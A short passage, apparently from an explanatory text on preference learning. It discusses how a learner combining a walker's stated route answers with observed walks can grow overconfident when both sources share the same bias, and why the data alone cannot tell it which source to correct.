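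These tests used random noise, so they don't show how either method performs when a source is consistently wrong. Sources can also agree and still be wrong. A walker who believes that C takes 15 minutes will reject it both on the map and on the way to the station, and a learner that treats the two rejections as independent evidence will become more confident in a false conclusion.

A learner could instead add an unknown offset to one of the sources. But the data fit equally well whether the answers put $w$ too high by 2 or the walks put it too low by 2, so somebody has to decide which source to correct. To do that, the learner has to find out why the sources differ, for example by asking which route the robot should use when the walker isn't outside in the cold.
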